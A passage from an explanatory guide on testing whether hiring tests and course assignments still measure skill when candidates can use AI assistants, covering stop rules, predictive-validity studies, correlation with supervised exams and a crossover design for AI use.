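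The shop should decide beforehand which result would make it withdraw the test. Woodworth and colleagues call this a stop rule. For example, the shop might withdraw the test if more than one copier passes or fewer than eight engineers do. If each copier had a 40% chance of passing, the shop would then keep the test only about 5% of the time. If all ten copiers fail, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than 26% of such people would pass. The markers' agreement gives further evidence on scoring, and the second task gives a first, rough idea of whether results carry over from one fault to another.

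To find out whether scores predict job performance, the shop has to keep every applicant's score and have managers, who haven't seen the scores, rate new hires on a fixed form after six months. Ideally, it would not use the test for hiring decisions at first, so that its hires include people with low scores. A shop that hires ten engineers a year would need more than eight years to reach 85 hires, and both the assistant and the test would have changed long before then. Employers that use the same test can pool their results, and vendors are best placed to organise this because they have far more candidates. Until someone does, a small employer can reasonably claim that candidates who copy from the assistant fail its test, but not that the test predicts job performance.

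### The smallest useful study for a course leader

A course leader can start by using a spreadsheet to correlate existing marks on the redesigned assignment with marks on a supervised exam that covers the same learning outcomes. With 60 students, a correlation of 0.5 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.67) would be comparable with what unsupervised work achieved before chatbots. A correlation near zero would be a reason to stop counting the assignment towards the grade until someone finds out why.

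It is harder to show that the new assignment is better than the old one. If the old one correlated with the exam at 0.2 and the new one at 0.5, comparing two classes of 60 would show a statistically significant difference less than half the time. The leader could combine data from several years or, in a larger course, randomly give half the class the old assignment and the other half the new one.

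The Georgia Tech design is a good model for testing how AI changes the ranking. The leader writes two tasks of similar difficulty and runs both under supervision. A random half of the class has the assistant for the first task and the other half has it for the second, so nobody has an unfair advantage overall. The leader then compares students' ranks with and without AI, and compares each set of ranks with the final exam results. A second marker should score about 20 scripts, since a low correlation may come from inconsistent marking rather than from AI. Before redesigning anything, the leader can run the first calculation on last year's marks to see how well the old assignment still measures students' skill.
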